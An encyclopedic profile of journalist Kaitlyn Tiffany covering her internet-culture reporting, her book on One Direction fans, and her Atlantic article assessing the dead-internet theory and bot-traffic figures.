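# Kaitlyn Tiffany: from The Verge to Internet-Culture Reporting at The Atlantic

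## Her career from The Verge to The Atlantic

Kaitlyn Tiffany is an American journalist who writes about what people do on the internet and its effects. She started at the technology website The Verge, moved to The Goods, the consumer section of the news site Vox, and joined The Atlantic, a US magazine, in 2019. In 2021 The Atlantic published her article on the "dead-internet theory", the claim that bots and AI have replaced most human activity online. She also wrote *Everything I Need I Get from You* (2022), a book about fans, and *The Housewives Underground* (2026), about women who questioned the official account of the Kennedy assassination.

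Tiffany reports on internet culture, meaning how people behave, gather and make things online, rather than on technology companies or their products. For example, she once spent a podcast episode on why phone owners keep thousands of old messages they will never reread. Much of her work concerns fandom, meaning the community of people devoted to a performer, story or team, and what they make and do together. A stan is a very devoted fan, especially one who campaigns for a performer on social media.

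Reporters who cover internet culture disagree about what the beat is. Karen Maniraho interviewed five of them, though not Tiffany, for Columbia Journalism Review's *Very Online* (2022). Ryan Broderick, who writes the newsletter Garbage Day, described the work as a mixture of anthropology, which explains to outsiders what an in-group is doing, and reporting on systems, since a strange event online usually happens on a platform owned by a company that politicians are watching. Taylor Lorenz, then at the Washington Post, disliked the phrase "internet culture" and said that for years people refused to accept that her work was technology reporting. Rebecca Jennings of Vox was mostly interested in how a platform changes what ordinary people care about and how they treat each other.

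In an interview on *Episode 178* of Fansplaining, a podcast about fandom, Tiffany described her beat as "online community, or internet platforms", which is close to Jennings's definition.

### The Verge

Tiffany's published biographies leave out her education. Her author page at Macmillan, which published her 2022 book, begins with The Verge, where she wrote about pop culture, fandom and online community. She told Fansplaining that she started there at 21, in her first job after college, with no idea what Android was. Her new colleagues asked whether she knew about Tumblr, a blogging platform popular with fans. She said she knew everything about it, but she actually knew only the part devoted to One Direction, the British boy band she had followed as a student.

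Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, says the site is about how technology makes people feel, which makes Tiffany a less odd hire for a website that reviews phones. She began with short posts for the site's blog, many of them about fans. When she became a full-time reporter and had to choose a beat, she emailed her editor that she didn't know what she cared about. He told her, more or less, that it was obviously fandom.

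Tiffany has since publicly criticized one of her early articles from this period. It was about "babygate", a false theory among some One Direction fans that a child born to Louis Tomlinson, one of the singers, was not his or did not exist. She explained the theory to general readers and made fun of it. Fans were furious, and in some parts of the fandom she became, by her own description, "somewhat reviled". She later said on Fansplaining that she did not think she had got anything wrong, but she regretted how she had handled tone and audience. She had treated joking on The Verge, which had something like 30 million page views a month, as no different from joking on Tumblr, but people on Tumblr were joking among themselves, while The Verge was exposing them to strangers.

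That criticism seems right, and it is more useful than the usual one about accuracy. A reporter can describe a subculture correctly and still harm it by changing who sees it. Tiffany says she would now ask why a conspiracy theory matters to the people around it and what it does to their relationships. That takes longer, because doing it properly means interviewing many people, which a reporter can't do for a blog post written in an afternoon.

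### Why'd You Push That Button

In the autumn of 2017, Tiffany and Ashley Carman, another Verge reporter, started a podcast called *Why'd You Push That Button*. Tiffany introduced its second episode in The Verge's *Why do you turn on read receipts?* (2017), describing the podcast's subject as the "tiny decisions your gadgets and apps force you to make". In nearly every episode, the hosts picked one small choice, asked friends, colleagues and strangers how they made it, and then took the answers to someone who had designed or studied the feature.

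Read receipts show a sender when you opened a message. Carman interviewed Lujayn Alhddad, who had researched them for a master's degree at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Alhddad found that people were happier to use receipts with partners and close friends than with acquaintances, because someone close already knows why you might be slow to answer. Many wanted to get receipts without sending them. Fifty-six percent of the teenagers in her study did not know the feature existed, although they used the messaging apps more than anyone else did. Whether it is rude to leave someone on "read" is therefore partly a question about default settings and privacy.

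The eighth episode better shows how Tiffany works. The Verge's *Why do you hold on to text threads?* (2017) is about why people keep enormous message histories from friends, relatives and former partners when they almost never look at them. The hosts talked to Nicola Fumo, a freelance writer with an elaborate system for saving the messages she cared about. They also called a former boyfriend of Tiffany's from college, who still had the thread that Tiffany had deleted, telling herself she needed the two gigabytes.

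Then they brought all this to Michelle Janning, a sociologist at Whitman College who had run a survey in 2013 on how people store romantic messages, on paper and on screens. Tiffany had read the work and asked about the "heating" and "cooling" of objects, terms that scholars of consumption use for where people put things. Shoes you no longer wear but aren't ready to throw out go to the basement to cool. By that logic, a love letter on the nightstand is hot, while one in a box under the bed is cool and so perhaps means less. Janning pointed out that the opposite could be just as true, since people also hide what is most precious to them.

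Tiffany asked how this would apply to text messages. Janning found that harder, and her best suggestion was a folder buried inside other folders, or one with a deliberately boring name such as "dictionaries", so that nobody who picked up the laptop would bother to look. Tiffany said she had felt nothing when she deleted the thread, but would "feel like a monster" if she threw out the inscribed books and birthday cards from the same relationship. Janning replied that throwing out a book is a strange and physically heavy act, while people swipe things away on their phones all day.

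The survey had also found that women were more likely than men to save romantic messages, but the men who saved them looked at them more often and tended to keep them out on desks and dressers. Those men may have been more attached to the letters, or, Janning said, they may not have put them away yet.

Two anecdotes and a survey that allows opposite readings can't settle why people keep their texts, and Janning said the same about several of her own results. The episode did well to take a habit most people would be embarrassed to find interesting and bring it to someone who had data on it. Tiffany's confession was also useful because it gave Janning a concrete case of one person treating paper and digital keepsakes from the same relationship differently, which is hard to get from a questionnaire.

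The podcast directory Play Podcasts lists 49 episodes of the show from 2017 to 2020, including 21 in 2018. The show was nominated at the 2019 Webby Awards, which honour work made for the internet.

### The Goods

Tiffany next worked at Vox's The Goods. Alibris, on its page *Kaitlyn Tiffany*, gives her title there as technology reporter, and Macmillan says she covered the same mix of technology and culture as she does now. Neither dates the move, but it happened after October 2017, when she still introduced herself as a blogger in The Verge's culture section, and before The Webby Awards' *Why'd You Push That Button?* (2019), which lists her in the credits as a reporter for Vox.

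She took the podcast with her. The Verge's *Why'd You Push That Button? season 4 debuts on May 15th* described the 2019 season as a joint production with The Goods. Its topics included why iPhone users judge people whose messages appear in green bubbles (the colour Apple gives to texts from other makes of phone) and why people keep anonymous accounts, and it also had a miniseries on death online. The green bubble would suit a consumer section well, since people have turned a product decision into a way of judging one another.

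In an episode listed by the podcast directory Chartable, Tiffany deactivated her Instagram account to see whether it would make her happier. She and Carman then spoke to people who had taken breaks from the app, a professor who had studied abstaining from social media, and Google, which was building software to help people put their phones down.

### The Atlantic

She moved to The Atlantic in 2019, and a December 2020 masthead lists her as a staff writer. Her work became slower. In *On learning as you go*, an interview with Watson (2022), she said that when a story feels substantial, she regresses into a "high school nerd" who must read 15 books before writing a word. She has trouble stopping and has lost whole days to surveys about cell phone use.

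Because web pages vanish, Tiffany relies on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old versions of websites, which she called the most important website ever created. When the archive doesn't have what she needs, she looks for a longtime member of a community who keeps a private collection of its jokes and images, and who can often find a half-remembered meme or at least confirm that it existed. She also emails academics, as she did for the podcast. She told Watson that a project has gone well when the interviews have greatly changed her original idea of the story.

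Tiffany told Lee in *Investigating the Harry Styles Puke Shrine With Kaitlyn Tiffany* that she considers herself legally and professionally free to quote anything posted in public. In practice she applies the lesson of babygate and is more selective. For her book on fans, she quoted women who had claimed a leading role in a conspiracy community and were influencing others. She did not quote abandoned blogs where someone had written something gross at 16 and never expected anyone to see it again.

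"Why the Internet Hates Amber Heard", which Tiffany wrote for The Atlantic in 2022, is about that spring's defamation trial between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard. Posts about the trial, many of them hostile to Heard, were reaching people who had no interest in it. Tiffany told the podcast Fansplaining that when users say they can't understand why something is all over their feeds, that is the first sign that fans are involved. She had avoided reading most of the other coverage before writing hers so that its assumptions wouldn't influence her. Elizabeth Minkel, a co-host of the podcast, pointed out that money was involved as well, because The Daily Wire, the conservative outlet co-founded by Ben Shapiro, had paid for advertisements against Heard on Facebook and Instagram. Tiffany agreed.

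Over the same years she wrote less about herself. She told Watson that when she was blogging in her early twenties she found herself "wildly entertaining" and put her own life into everything, but that she has scaled this back at The Atlantic. She continued her personal writing in *Famous People*, a newsletter she writes with her friend Lizzie Plaugic, which the two had kept up for almost six years when she spoke to Catucci in *My Internet*. They also wrote a book together, *On Nobody Famous: Guesting, Gossiping, Gallivanting*, which Penguin Random House's *Kaitlyn Tiffany* calls a collection. Judging by the subtitle, the book is about social life rather than platforms, and its title seems to play on the newsletter's.

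### Criticism of the beat

The reporters interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review were critical of their own field. Jennings worried most that journalists manufacture the trends they claim to cover. She had seen the TikTok video that introduced "cheugy", a word for things slightly out of fashion, long before it became famous, and hadn't considered it significant. She thought press coverage, rather than the video, made the word popular. She also refused to report on "West Elm Caleb", a New York man whom TikTok users had shamed over his behaviour on dates, and instead wrote about why ordinary people who behave badly in ordinary ways should not become nationally known.

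Tiffany has made much the same complaint. She told Fansplaining that a classic failure of the beat is the article announcing that everyone on TikTok is doing something when it's "like, four people". She is also wary of being fooled. Her example was a story about a Chinese Wikipedia editor who had invented elaborate articles on medieval Russian history. The story described the editor as a bored housewife, but its only source for this was the editor, who had been lying about everything else.

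Tiffany told Catucci, however, that she mostly stays off TikTok because it would wreck her attention span, and that this leaves a "pretty big" gap in her knowledge of her beat. Lorenz, by contrast, has three TikTok accounts and more than thirty on Instagram, some of which she set up to see which posts the recommendation algorithms choose for other kinds of people. Tiffany's choice is easy to sympathise with, but she works best from archives, old posts and long interviews, which suit Tumblr much better than an app that shows every user a different stream of short videos.

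Lorenz also said that media companies treat the work as fluff and leave one person to walk into "the war zone that is the internet" every day. For weeks after Tiffany wrote about child-trafficking conspiracy theories, every one of her tweets drew about ten replies accusing her of being a pedophile. She didn't notice until someone told her, because she had muted notifications from strangers, but she said that muting does not solve a sustained campaign of harassment.

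The sharpest criticism in the Columbia Journalism Review interviews was about who gets these jobs. Jennings called the beat very white and very middle class, and said it needed far more people from outside New York and Los Angeles. Jason Parham, who covers Black life online for Wired, said the magazine had traditionally given little attention to Black people on the internet, and that culture desks often lack the staff to cover what they should. Tiffany fits the geographic pattern, as she lives in Brooklyn and has spent her career at large national publications.

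Tiffany has noticed one result of the narrowness Parham described. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, K-pop fans (followers of Korean pop music) helped crash police apps. Reporters loved the story, but their vague coverage annoyed Tiffany. They treated the fans as a single mass of teenagers with no particular nationality who had all just discovered politics. She said anyone who had looked properly would have found those fandoms constantly bickering about what their politics were.

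## Her 2022 book on fans and the internet

In June 2022, Farrar, Straus and Giroux published *Everything I Need I Get from You*, with the subtitle *How Fangirls Created the Internet as We Know It*. A fangirl is a girl or woman who is an intense fan. Tiffany, who was one, doesn't use the word as an insult, though many people do. She writes mainly about the fans of One Direction. The music executive Simon Cowell put the band together in 2010 from five teenagers who had entered The X Factor, a British television talent show, as solo singers. The band came third and, according to Every's admiring review, *The Screaming Fangirls Who Forged the Internet* (2022), later became the first in American chart history whose first four albums all debuted at number one. It has been on hiatus since 2016.

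### How the book came about

Tiffany began talking to her agent about a book on fans in 2019. She told Kalb in *Q&A with Kaitlyn Tiffany* (2022) that from 2016 to 2018 everyone wanted to know how the internet was affecting boys and men. Reporters kept explaining incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it) and the young men who trolled people on behalf of Donald Trump. By 2019 readers felt they understood. Hardly anyone had asked what women were doing online, apart from becoming Instagram influencers. Tiffany thought women's communities were neither dark enough to alarm people nor wholesome enough to inspire them.

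Academics had already written a lot about fandom, but Tiffany told Hickey in *Kaitlyn Tiffany on how fangirls forged the internet* that she hadn't found a satisfying explanation for general readers of how fandom and internet culture were connected.

Tiffany first planned a set of short pieces about different fandoms. Her agent said that wouldn't sell, and she came to think it wouldn't have worked anyway, because a handful of fandoms couldn't represent them all and she would have been a stranger in most of them. She chose One Direction's fandom, which she already knew. As she told Fansplaining, she had hated her first year of college, gone home for the summer and seen the band's 2013 documentary with her younger sisters, and it gradually charmed her. When she went back to college, the band's fans were all over Tumblr, and she spent her spare time there reposting other people's jokes but not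 making her own. She also needed a fandom whose history she could remember, because old Tumblr posts are so hard to find.

### From fans to everyone else

Tiffany argues that fans were among the first heavy users of the internet and developed their own ways of joking and campaigning there, which other people then picked up.

Her example of early use is the WELL, a paid online forum in California. Fans of the rock band the Grateful Dead were its most enthusiastic users, and one of its early operators credited them with keeping it solvent. Tiffany is too young to have used it and relied on a published history, *The Virtual Community*. She found the same pattern with each new service she looked into. In BuzzFeed News' *A Retired One Direction Fangirl Shares The Highs And Lows*, she explained that fans don't have to work out what a new platform is for, because they want to find each other, share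 what they make and promote the people they love.

One Direction became famous just as teenagers were joining social media, and the band's fans used Tumblr and Twitter differently. Tumblr had no public follower counts, its search function barely worked, and anyone could start again overnight under a new name. Outsiders found it confusing, so fans could build jokes and stories there without much scrutiny. They went to Twitter to be noticed. In *How fandom built the internet as we know it, with Kaitlyn Tiffany*, Tiffany told Patel that Tumblr was for curation, while "Twitter is a spam platform".

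Tiffany came across the best example of their organising while working at The Verge. As she remembers it, this was around the release of the first solo single by Harry Styles, the band's most famous member. Fans wanted the song to chart as high as possible. Each fan could buy it only once on iTunes, Apple's music shop, but a copy bought as a gift also counted as a sale. Apple allowed gifts only within a country, so a fan in Lebanon whose friends all owned the song had nobody to give it to. A Tumblr user kept a huge spreadsheet of people willing to give or receive the song, sorted by country, and matched them in pairs. Fans outside the US also used VPNs, software that disguises where a computer is, so that their Spotify plays would count towards the US charts. The publisher's lawyer asked Tiffany to rewrite this part of the book because it read like instructions.

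Publishers Weekly's starred review of *Everything I Need I Get from You* (2022) cites the streaming campaign as proof that fans can sway the Billboard charts "with ease". But Tiffany told Hickey that too few people took part to make a real difference, and that one person can only play a song so many times in a day. The gifting scheme might have added 30 or 40 downloads. Most fans knew their efforts had little effect, and she compares them to sports fans who put on a lucky outfit before a match.

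Fans had more success with "Project No Control". They decided that an album track deserved to be a single and in effect released it themselves, by buying it, giving it to each other, pestering radio stations and getting it trending on Twitter.

The clearest example of these habits spreading beyond fans is a joke about being hit by a celebrity's car. The Tumblr blog bad1dimagines published very short, morbid fantasies about the band, written over pictures. One showed the outfit you wear when Niall Horan, Tiffany's favourite member, hits you with his car. BuzzFeed News credits the band's fans with creating the phrase "I want [X] to run me over with their car", which people still use about celebrities they find attractive. Companies now post other fan phrases, such as "we have no choice but to stan".

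Tiffany thinks much more than slang has spread from fandom. She told Patel that Twitter users learned from stans to call everything either the best or the worst thing in the world. She also said that liberals came to talk about Senator Elizabeth Warren and Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as if they were favourite characters on *Glee*, a television musical with a large fandom.

### The shrine

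In October 2014, on the way back from a hike in Los Angeles, Styles had his driver pull over so he could vomit beside the freeway, and photographers caught it on camera. According to Somers in Bookforum, a fan then put up a sign there reading "Harry Styles Threw-Up Here" and posted a picture of it on Instagram. Styles later called the shrine interesting but "a little niche, maybe", in a remark quoted on Macmillan's page for *Everything I Need I Get from You*.

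Five years later, Tiffany went looking for it and found its maker by messaging her on Instagram. She also interviewed "the Harry Fairy", who had scattered thousands of tiny pictures of a pregnant Styles around college campuses in Utah and Nevada. These two were joking about themselves at least as much as about Styles, though people who picture fangirls as hysterical don't usually credit them with a sense of humour. "At its best," Tiffany writes, "fandom is a joke that never ends." She told Lee that many of the people behind these jokes were surprised to hear from her and had never thought about why they did it.

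Tiffany also takes the shrine as an example of how easily such things get lost. In a passage quoted in Nevins's Gawker review, *Meet Me at the Roadside Shrine to Harry Styles's Vomit*, she writes that it survives mainly because she was willing to wade through broken links to find it. Tumblr users often delete their blogs and start again, and whatever they made disappears too. In *Everything I Need I Get from You*, a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Tiffany says that Know Your Meme, a site that presents itself as a full record of internet jokes, didn't have the moments she needed, but the woman who runs bad1dimagines did. When strangers asked her why Liam Payne, another member of the band, was supposedly afraid of spoons, she would find the old links and repost them with her answer. Tiffany connects this with *Rogue Archives* (2016), in which the scholar Abigail De Kosnik argues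 that libraries and museums were never designed for material that keeps multiplying, so amateurs have to preserve it by constantly reminding each other of it.

### How she researched it

Tiffany began with the academic literature because she thought it would be wrong to write as if nobody had studied fans before. In September 2019 she posted an online form asking One Direction fans to talk to her. About 300 were willing, and about 50 others sent jokes or told her to get a job. She interviewed about 30 by phone and dozens more by email or Tumblr message. Two years later, she contacted everyone she had quoted to check that she had described them accurately, according to the *Everything I Need I Get From You* entry on Fanlore, a wiki written by fans.

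She told Kalb that she followed "no true scientific process to speak of". People who volunteer to discuss a band they loved years ago are likely to be the ones it mattered to most, so the interviews can't show how common any experience was, but they are better evidence of how much fans differ. One fan, Angela, has grown closer to her daughter through the band, though her colleagues don't understand her love of it. Almost everyone Tiffany interviewed said that fandom had mattered more to them at times of crisis or change.

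Tiffany puts herself in the book for a similar reason. She told Fansplaining that a statement like "fandom helps a person to understand their life" means nothing without an example, so she used her own.

She also read old newspapers, mostly about the Beatles, whose screaming fans are still the standard picture of a fangirl. Reporters wrote that girls had torn up hotel carpets the band had walked on, or drained a swimming pool and sold the water in little bottles. One reporter described bones "snapping like twigs" in the crowd. Tiffany doubts that much of this would get past a modern fact-checker. She was more struck that the reporters had almost never spoken to the girls, and that when they did, they asked one question designed to make the girls look stupid. Her own approach was to ask screaming fans follow-up questions.

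### The secret romance and the fake child

The longest-running fight in the fandom began with fan fiction. Fans have long written stories that pair off characters from books and television, a practice they call "shipping", and some wrote about Styles and his bandmate Louis Tomlinson as a couple they named "Larry Stylinson". Stories about real people had once been taboo among fans, who shared them by letter or private mailing list, but on Tumblr fans posted them openly. Tiffany considers this stage harmless. Then some readers, known as Larries, decided that the romance was real and that the band's managers were forcing the two men to hide it. When Tomlinson had a son with a former girlfriend, Larries claimed that the baby was a doll, and later that he was a hired actor or another man's child. Tiffany had once made fun of this theory, known as "babygate", at The Verge.

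Both theories are unfounded, and Tomlinson publicly denied the romance. Believers built their case from the enormous amount of footage the band produced. They would film a whole concert, cut out the few seconds in which the two men seemed to look at each other, and circulate those as a loop. They also slowed down blurry clips and captioned unintelligible speech, so that viewers who trusted the caption writer would hear the words. Fans had a reason to keep looking, because they could gain standing on Tumblr by noticing something everyone else had missed.

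The theories survived contrary evidence because a handful of influential women on Tumblr kept reinterpreting it. When Tomlinson tweeted that the romance was "bullshit", they said that management controlled his account and that fans should look for subtler signals, such as the time of a post or the colours in a picture. Believers could therefore treat a denial as further proof. They also accused doubters of homophobia, which made it harder for other fans to object.

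The women around the band suffered most directly. Fans sent death threats to the two men's girlfriends and abusive messages to their relatives, according to Liber's review, *Is This Just Fan-Tasy?* (2022). Believers studied pictures of the mother's body and tried to chart her menstrual cycle.

Tiffany was surprised by how many fans had been hurt too. Some had joined in the abuse at 14 and were ashamed of it by 17. Gay and bisexual fans who brought rainbow flags to concerts heard Payne attribute the flags to the conspiracy theory. Em, a Black fan, was upset by a video of Tomlinson using a short form of a racist slur. She felt betrayed when believers insisted that management had made him say it to seem more like a typical straight young man.

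Larries objected to the book years before it was published. When the 2019 form appeared, they told each other not to take part, and some complained that Tiffany was following their blogs, including those of minors, without consent. One became convinced that "Kaitlyn Tiffany" was a false name, posted about it about 90 times in one night and wrote to the publisher. Only one believer gave Tiffany an interview. Tiffany admitted to Fansplaining that when only one side will talk, "you're kind of naturally sympathetic to them".

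After publication, a believer who otherwise liked the book called these chapters one-sided and said that such an old and popular theory deserved some space. That is a poor argument, since the number of people who believe something about a stranger's private life is not evidence for it. Another fan, quoted on the same Fanlore page, found the treatment fair but "ungenerous" and wanted more about why so many people became so invested. That complaint is stronger, because Tiffany has only one believer on the record. She can describe how the theories worked, but she is less able to explain what their remaining believers got from them.

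Some believers also resented comparisons with QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump is secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. Tiffany told Hickey that she doesn't see many strong similarities, but she thinks both appeal to people partly because anyone can find a clue.

The book also describes harassment by fans other than the Larries. Fans threatened to mutilate a GQ reporter and sent death threats to the teenage daughter of a woman rumoured to be the rapper Jay-Z's mistress. Such harassment predates the internet. In 1929, admirers of the singer Rudy Vallée sent thousands of letters, some with death threats, to a newspaper columnist who had insulted him.

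Tiffany compares these campaigns to Gamergate, the mass harassment of women in and around video games that began in 2014. She thinks stans have never done anything on that scale, but that the mechanics are similar: a close-knit group picks an enemy, agrees how to spread the message and rewards whoever is most dedicated, all while feeling morally superior. She doesn't expect Taylor Swift to spend all day on Twitter telling fans to be nice, but she blames celebrities who tag a critic in a post, because they know what will happen.

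### Did fangirls create the internet?

Reason's *Everything I Need I Get from You Gives a Fangirl's View* describes the One Direction fandom as a microcosm of everything else online, with its in-jokes, networked power and conspiracy theories. That seems right, but one part of the internet can resemble the rest without having produced it. To show that fans created a habit, you would need to find it among fans first and then trace its spread. This is possible with a phrase but much harder with the mood of Twitter, where journalists, politicians and advertisers also competed for attention. Tiffany told Patel that people learned how to dominate a conversation by watching either fandom or Gamergate.

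The evidence for fans' influence is strongest for Tumblr. Allison McCracken, an academic, told Tiffany that Tumblr became the main platform for fans because the *Harry Potter*, *Glee* and One Direction fandoms all took off there at once. Twitter had to adapt as well. In 2009 and 2010, some of its most enthusiastic users baffled its staff because they also gamed its trending topics list, posted material they didn't own and sometimes harassed people.

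Other facts fit the subtitle less well. Many of Tiffany's interviewees discovered the band because YouTube's recommendation algorithm kept showing them its videos, so the platforms were shaping the fandom too. Instagram had much less fan activity, and she told Patel that she didn't really know why. The Grateful Dead's followers are good evidence that fans were early users, but they aren't evidence about girls.

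The strongest case for the word "created" comes from fan fiction, which Tiffany mostly leaves out. In 2007 a fan fiction writer known as astolat proposed that fans build their own publishing site, since they already included coders, designers and project managers. Fans then built Archive of Our Own, and Increment's *A frontend of our own* (2020) describes how it won a Hugo, a major science fiction award. Tiffany told Patel that she had written less about such sites because she isn't an avid reader of fan fiction.

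So fans built some of the social internet and strongly influenced a few of its most visible platforms, which is much less than the book's subtitle suggests. Tiffany doesn't defend the subtitle very hard. She told Fansplaining it was the broadest phrase she could think of that "semi-represented" the book. Her agent had wanted something sweeping and pointed out that a man would cheerfully call his book "How Canned Anchovies Explain the Entire World". In her introduction, Tiffany instead sets out to explain why she and millions of others needed One Direction so badly. Thirty long conversations with fans are much better evidence for that than for the subtitle.

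### Reviews

The New York Times Book Review included the book in its 100 notable books of 2022, according to Pan Macmillan's *Everything I Need I Get from You*. Nevins, once a devoted fan of the Jonas Brothers, called it "sharp and very funny" and liked that Tiffany took fans seriously without talking down to them. But he found some of the band's history too long and didn't understand a few of the memes, even though he knows the slang. Tiffany had anticipated that problem, telling Lee how hard it is to make a meme funny rather than dry when describing it to someone who has never seen it.

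Liber's reviewer found the book persuasive about the pleasure of fandom but, as the mother of a teenage daughter, did not expect fans' energy to change the world for the better. Tiffany is also unsure, and near the end she asks whether all this effort "translate[s] into power for anyone in particular". She told Patel that she wanted readers to come away ambivalent, without seeing fans as sick or expecting them to save the world.

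Kirkus Reviews called *How Fangirls Created the Internet as We Know It* a memoir wrapped in an ethnographic analysis. Tiffany was pleased, but told Kalb it hadn't occurred to her that the book was primarily a memoir.

The complaint Tiffany hears most often is that she says at the start that the book is not about One Direction, but it is. Flourish Klink, a host of Fansplaining, had the same reaction but enjoyed the book anyway. Tiffany conceded the point and said she might leave that sentence out if she could go back.

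## The dead-internet article and her reporting on AI

On 31 August 2021, before Tiffany's book on fans came out, The Atlantic published her article on the dead-internet theory. In its full form, the theory claims that somebody deliberately replaced people with AI and bots (accounts or programs that post or interact automatically). The article ran under two headlines, "Maybe You Missed It, but the Internet 'Died' Five Years Ago" and "The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True", the second of which fairly summarizes her view.

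### The article

Tiffany (2021) opens *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True* with a Twitter search for the phrase "i hate texting". One account had posted "i hate texting i just want to hold ur hand" and received 16,000 likes. Another got nearly 33,000 for "i hate texting just come live with me", and a third got more than 48,000 for "i hate texting i just wanna kiss u". The accounts also looked alike, with a glowing heart or a pink orb as the profile picture. Some Twitter users doubted that real people with crushes ran these accounts and cited them as evidence for the dead-internet theory.

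The similar posts are weak evidence. Anyone on Twitter could see how many likes a post had, so a person who wanted attention had good reason to copy a successful one and change the verb. One person could also have run all three accounts. To rule out these explanations, you would need to know who controlled the accounts and whether the likes came from people, which a search page doesn't show.

Tiffany had come across the theory in January 2021 on Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, a small online forum. A user called IlluminatiPirate had started a thread there, "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake", which became the main text for people interested in the idea. Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) quotes her summary of the theory at length. IlluminatiPirate believed that the internet had died in 2016 or early 2017 and was now "empty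 and devoid of people", and that AI had made much of what people seemed to be posting. Bots had supposedly spread this material, perhaps with the help of influencers on corporate payrolls. IlluminatiPirate also claimed that the corporations were working with the government to control people's thoughts and sell them things, and accused the US government of "gaslighting" the whole world with AI.

The idea was older than the thread. Know Your Meme's *Dead Internet Theory* traces it to a September 2019 post on either 4chan or Wizardchan, two message boards where people rarely use their names. A 4chan user shared the post again a year later and got more than 330 replies. The anonymous writer relied mostly on personal experience, saying that people they knew online had vanished without saying goodbye and that 4chan threads seemed to come back a year later with the same pictures and replies. The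 writer also said that new fiction all seemed to follow one template and that some threads appeared on a phone but not in a computer's browser.

All of this has more ordinary explanations. People get bored with forums and leave, others repost old threads, and websites often send phones a different version of a page.

Know Your Meme also reports that the Agora Road thread includes a picture of someone using ChatGPT to fake a reply on 4chan. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022, 15 months after Tiffany's article, so either somebody added the picture later or it shows a different program. Software that could write passable text already existed when she was reporting, but very few people had used it.

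Tiffany doesn't take the plot seriously. She describes the thread as full of casually offensive language and writes that the conspirators' aim is, "of course", to control our thoughts and get us to buy stuff. She also interviewed Caroline Busta, founder of the media platform New Models, who called the conspiracy part a "paranoid fantasy" but agreed with the overall idea. Tiffany reaches much the same conclusion. In a line quoted in The Swaddle's *What the ‘Dead Internet Theory’ Predicted About the Future of Digital Life*, she writes that most of the internet's conspiracy theorists are boring, gullible or politically odd, but "the dead-internet people kind of have a point".

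The point she grants them is mainly about people. The big platforms encourage users to keep repeating the same conversations and outrage, so that they "may find themselves acting like bots", reacting on impulse to posts that somebody probably wrote to get that reaction. This would explain the "i hate texting" tweets even if a different lovesick teenager had typed each one. Someone who finds such posts mechanical has noticed something real about them but may be wrong about who wrote them.

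Tiffany was gentler with the dead-internet theory than with the fan conspiracy theories in her book, perhaps because the fan theories had led people to harass women and a child's family, while the dead-internet theory has no particular victim.

### Two claims that need different evidence

IlluminatiPirate ran together a claim about numbers, that bots have displaced people, and a claim about intent, that somebody planned it.

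Researchers testing the claim about numbers would need a random sample of posts or accounts and a reliable way to tell which had a person behind them, and they would have to repeat the count over several years. They would also have to consider how many people saw each post, since a million posts that nobody reads don't displace anyone. Even a large rise in bots wouldn't prove the claim, because people might be posting as much as ever. The platforms have most of the data needed, and outsiders can see little of it.

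None of those counts would help test the claim about intent, because spammers, scammers and people who fake clicks on advertisements all have their own reasons to run bots, without a common plan. Evidence of such a plan would be internal documents, contracts with the paid influencers, or testimony from people who had worked on it, and there ought to be plenty if the theory were true. Scroll.media's *Will There Be More Bots Than People?* points out that bot farms cost money to run, and that producing AI content costs more. An operation that replaced most of the internet would have needed an enormous budget and staff, and someone would probably have talked by now.

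Governments do run fake accounts, but a campaign to influence one election, or one country's view of a war, is far from replacing everyone online.

Boing Boing's writer thought the theory came closest to the truth on motive. Companies do use data about people to sell them things, but they do it openly, so they need no secret group behind them. Futurism's *Creepy Conspiracy Theory Claims the Internet “Died” Years Ago* similarly blamed algorithms and a handful of corporations for making the internet feel less natural. It assured readers that people still made much of what they saw, from memes to annoying tweets, though neither outlet offered a count.

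### How much of the internet is automated?

The figures people usually cite are about traffic. Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, gives two. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, attributed nearly one-third of internet traffic over the previous 12 months to bots. Imperva, a security company, put the share at nearly 50 percent. Cloudflare has since given a figure of around 64 percent.

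These companies count the requests that reach the websites they serve and use software to judge which ones came from a program. They have different customers and ways of identifying bots, which probably explains some of the gap. Both also sell protection against bots, so a high number helps their business, but it could still be accurate.

The bigger problem is that traffic figures count page requests, not posts. A program that copies ten thousand pages for a search engine creates a lot of traffic without writing anything. AI companies use similar programs to collect text for training their models, which raises the bot share even if people wrote everything on the pages. So traffic figures are useful to someone who runs a website and pays for its servers, but you can't tell much from them about whether the people posting on a forum are real.

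A share of around half isn't new either. In 2016 Imperva examined 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 randomly selected web domains and found that programs made 52 percent of the visits, a finding Tiffany's article drew on. The share was already that high long before ChatGPT, so a similar figure in 2025 is hard to read as proof that AI has driven people out, though believers may like that the 2016 finding matches the year the internet supposedly died. IlluminatiPirate's worldview includes a government plot, which a count of requests can't confirm or refute, so Rogelberg is wrong to write that data from security firms "increasingly confirms the worldview."

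Predictions have been less careful than the measurements. Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies suggested that if GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT, were to "get loose", AI might generate 99 to 99.9 percent of online content by sometime between 2025 and 2030. The Swaddle reported this as a prediction of nearly 99 percent by 2025 or 2026, without making the condition clear.

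### How the idea came back

The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* credits Tiffany's essay with bringing the theory to the mainstream. That seems right, since Boing Boing and Futurism both got the theory from her. She had noticed that its audience was already growing because true believers, trolls and curious people kept discussing it. After her article, three videos by the YouTube channel All Time drew more than 1.8 million views in total, according to Know Your Meme.

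For some people, the appeal was closer to that of a ghost story. A 2023 essay in The New Atlantis describes an imagined moment when you realise that everyone you talk to online is a bot, that you can't tell which few might not be, and that you may have been alone for a long time.

By then the phrase was also losing its connection to the original conspiracy theory. In 2023, people on X (formerly Twitter) used it when they saw meaningless replies under popular posts and suspected bots. Other users answered that plenty of real people are "vapid and brainless", which is similar to what Tiffany had argued in politer terms.

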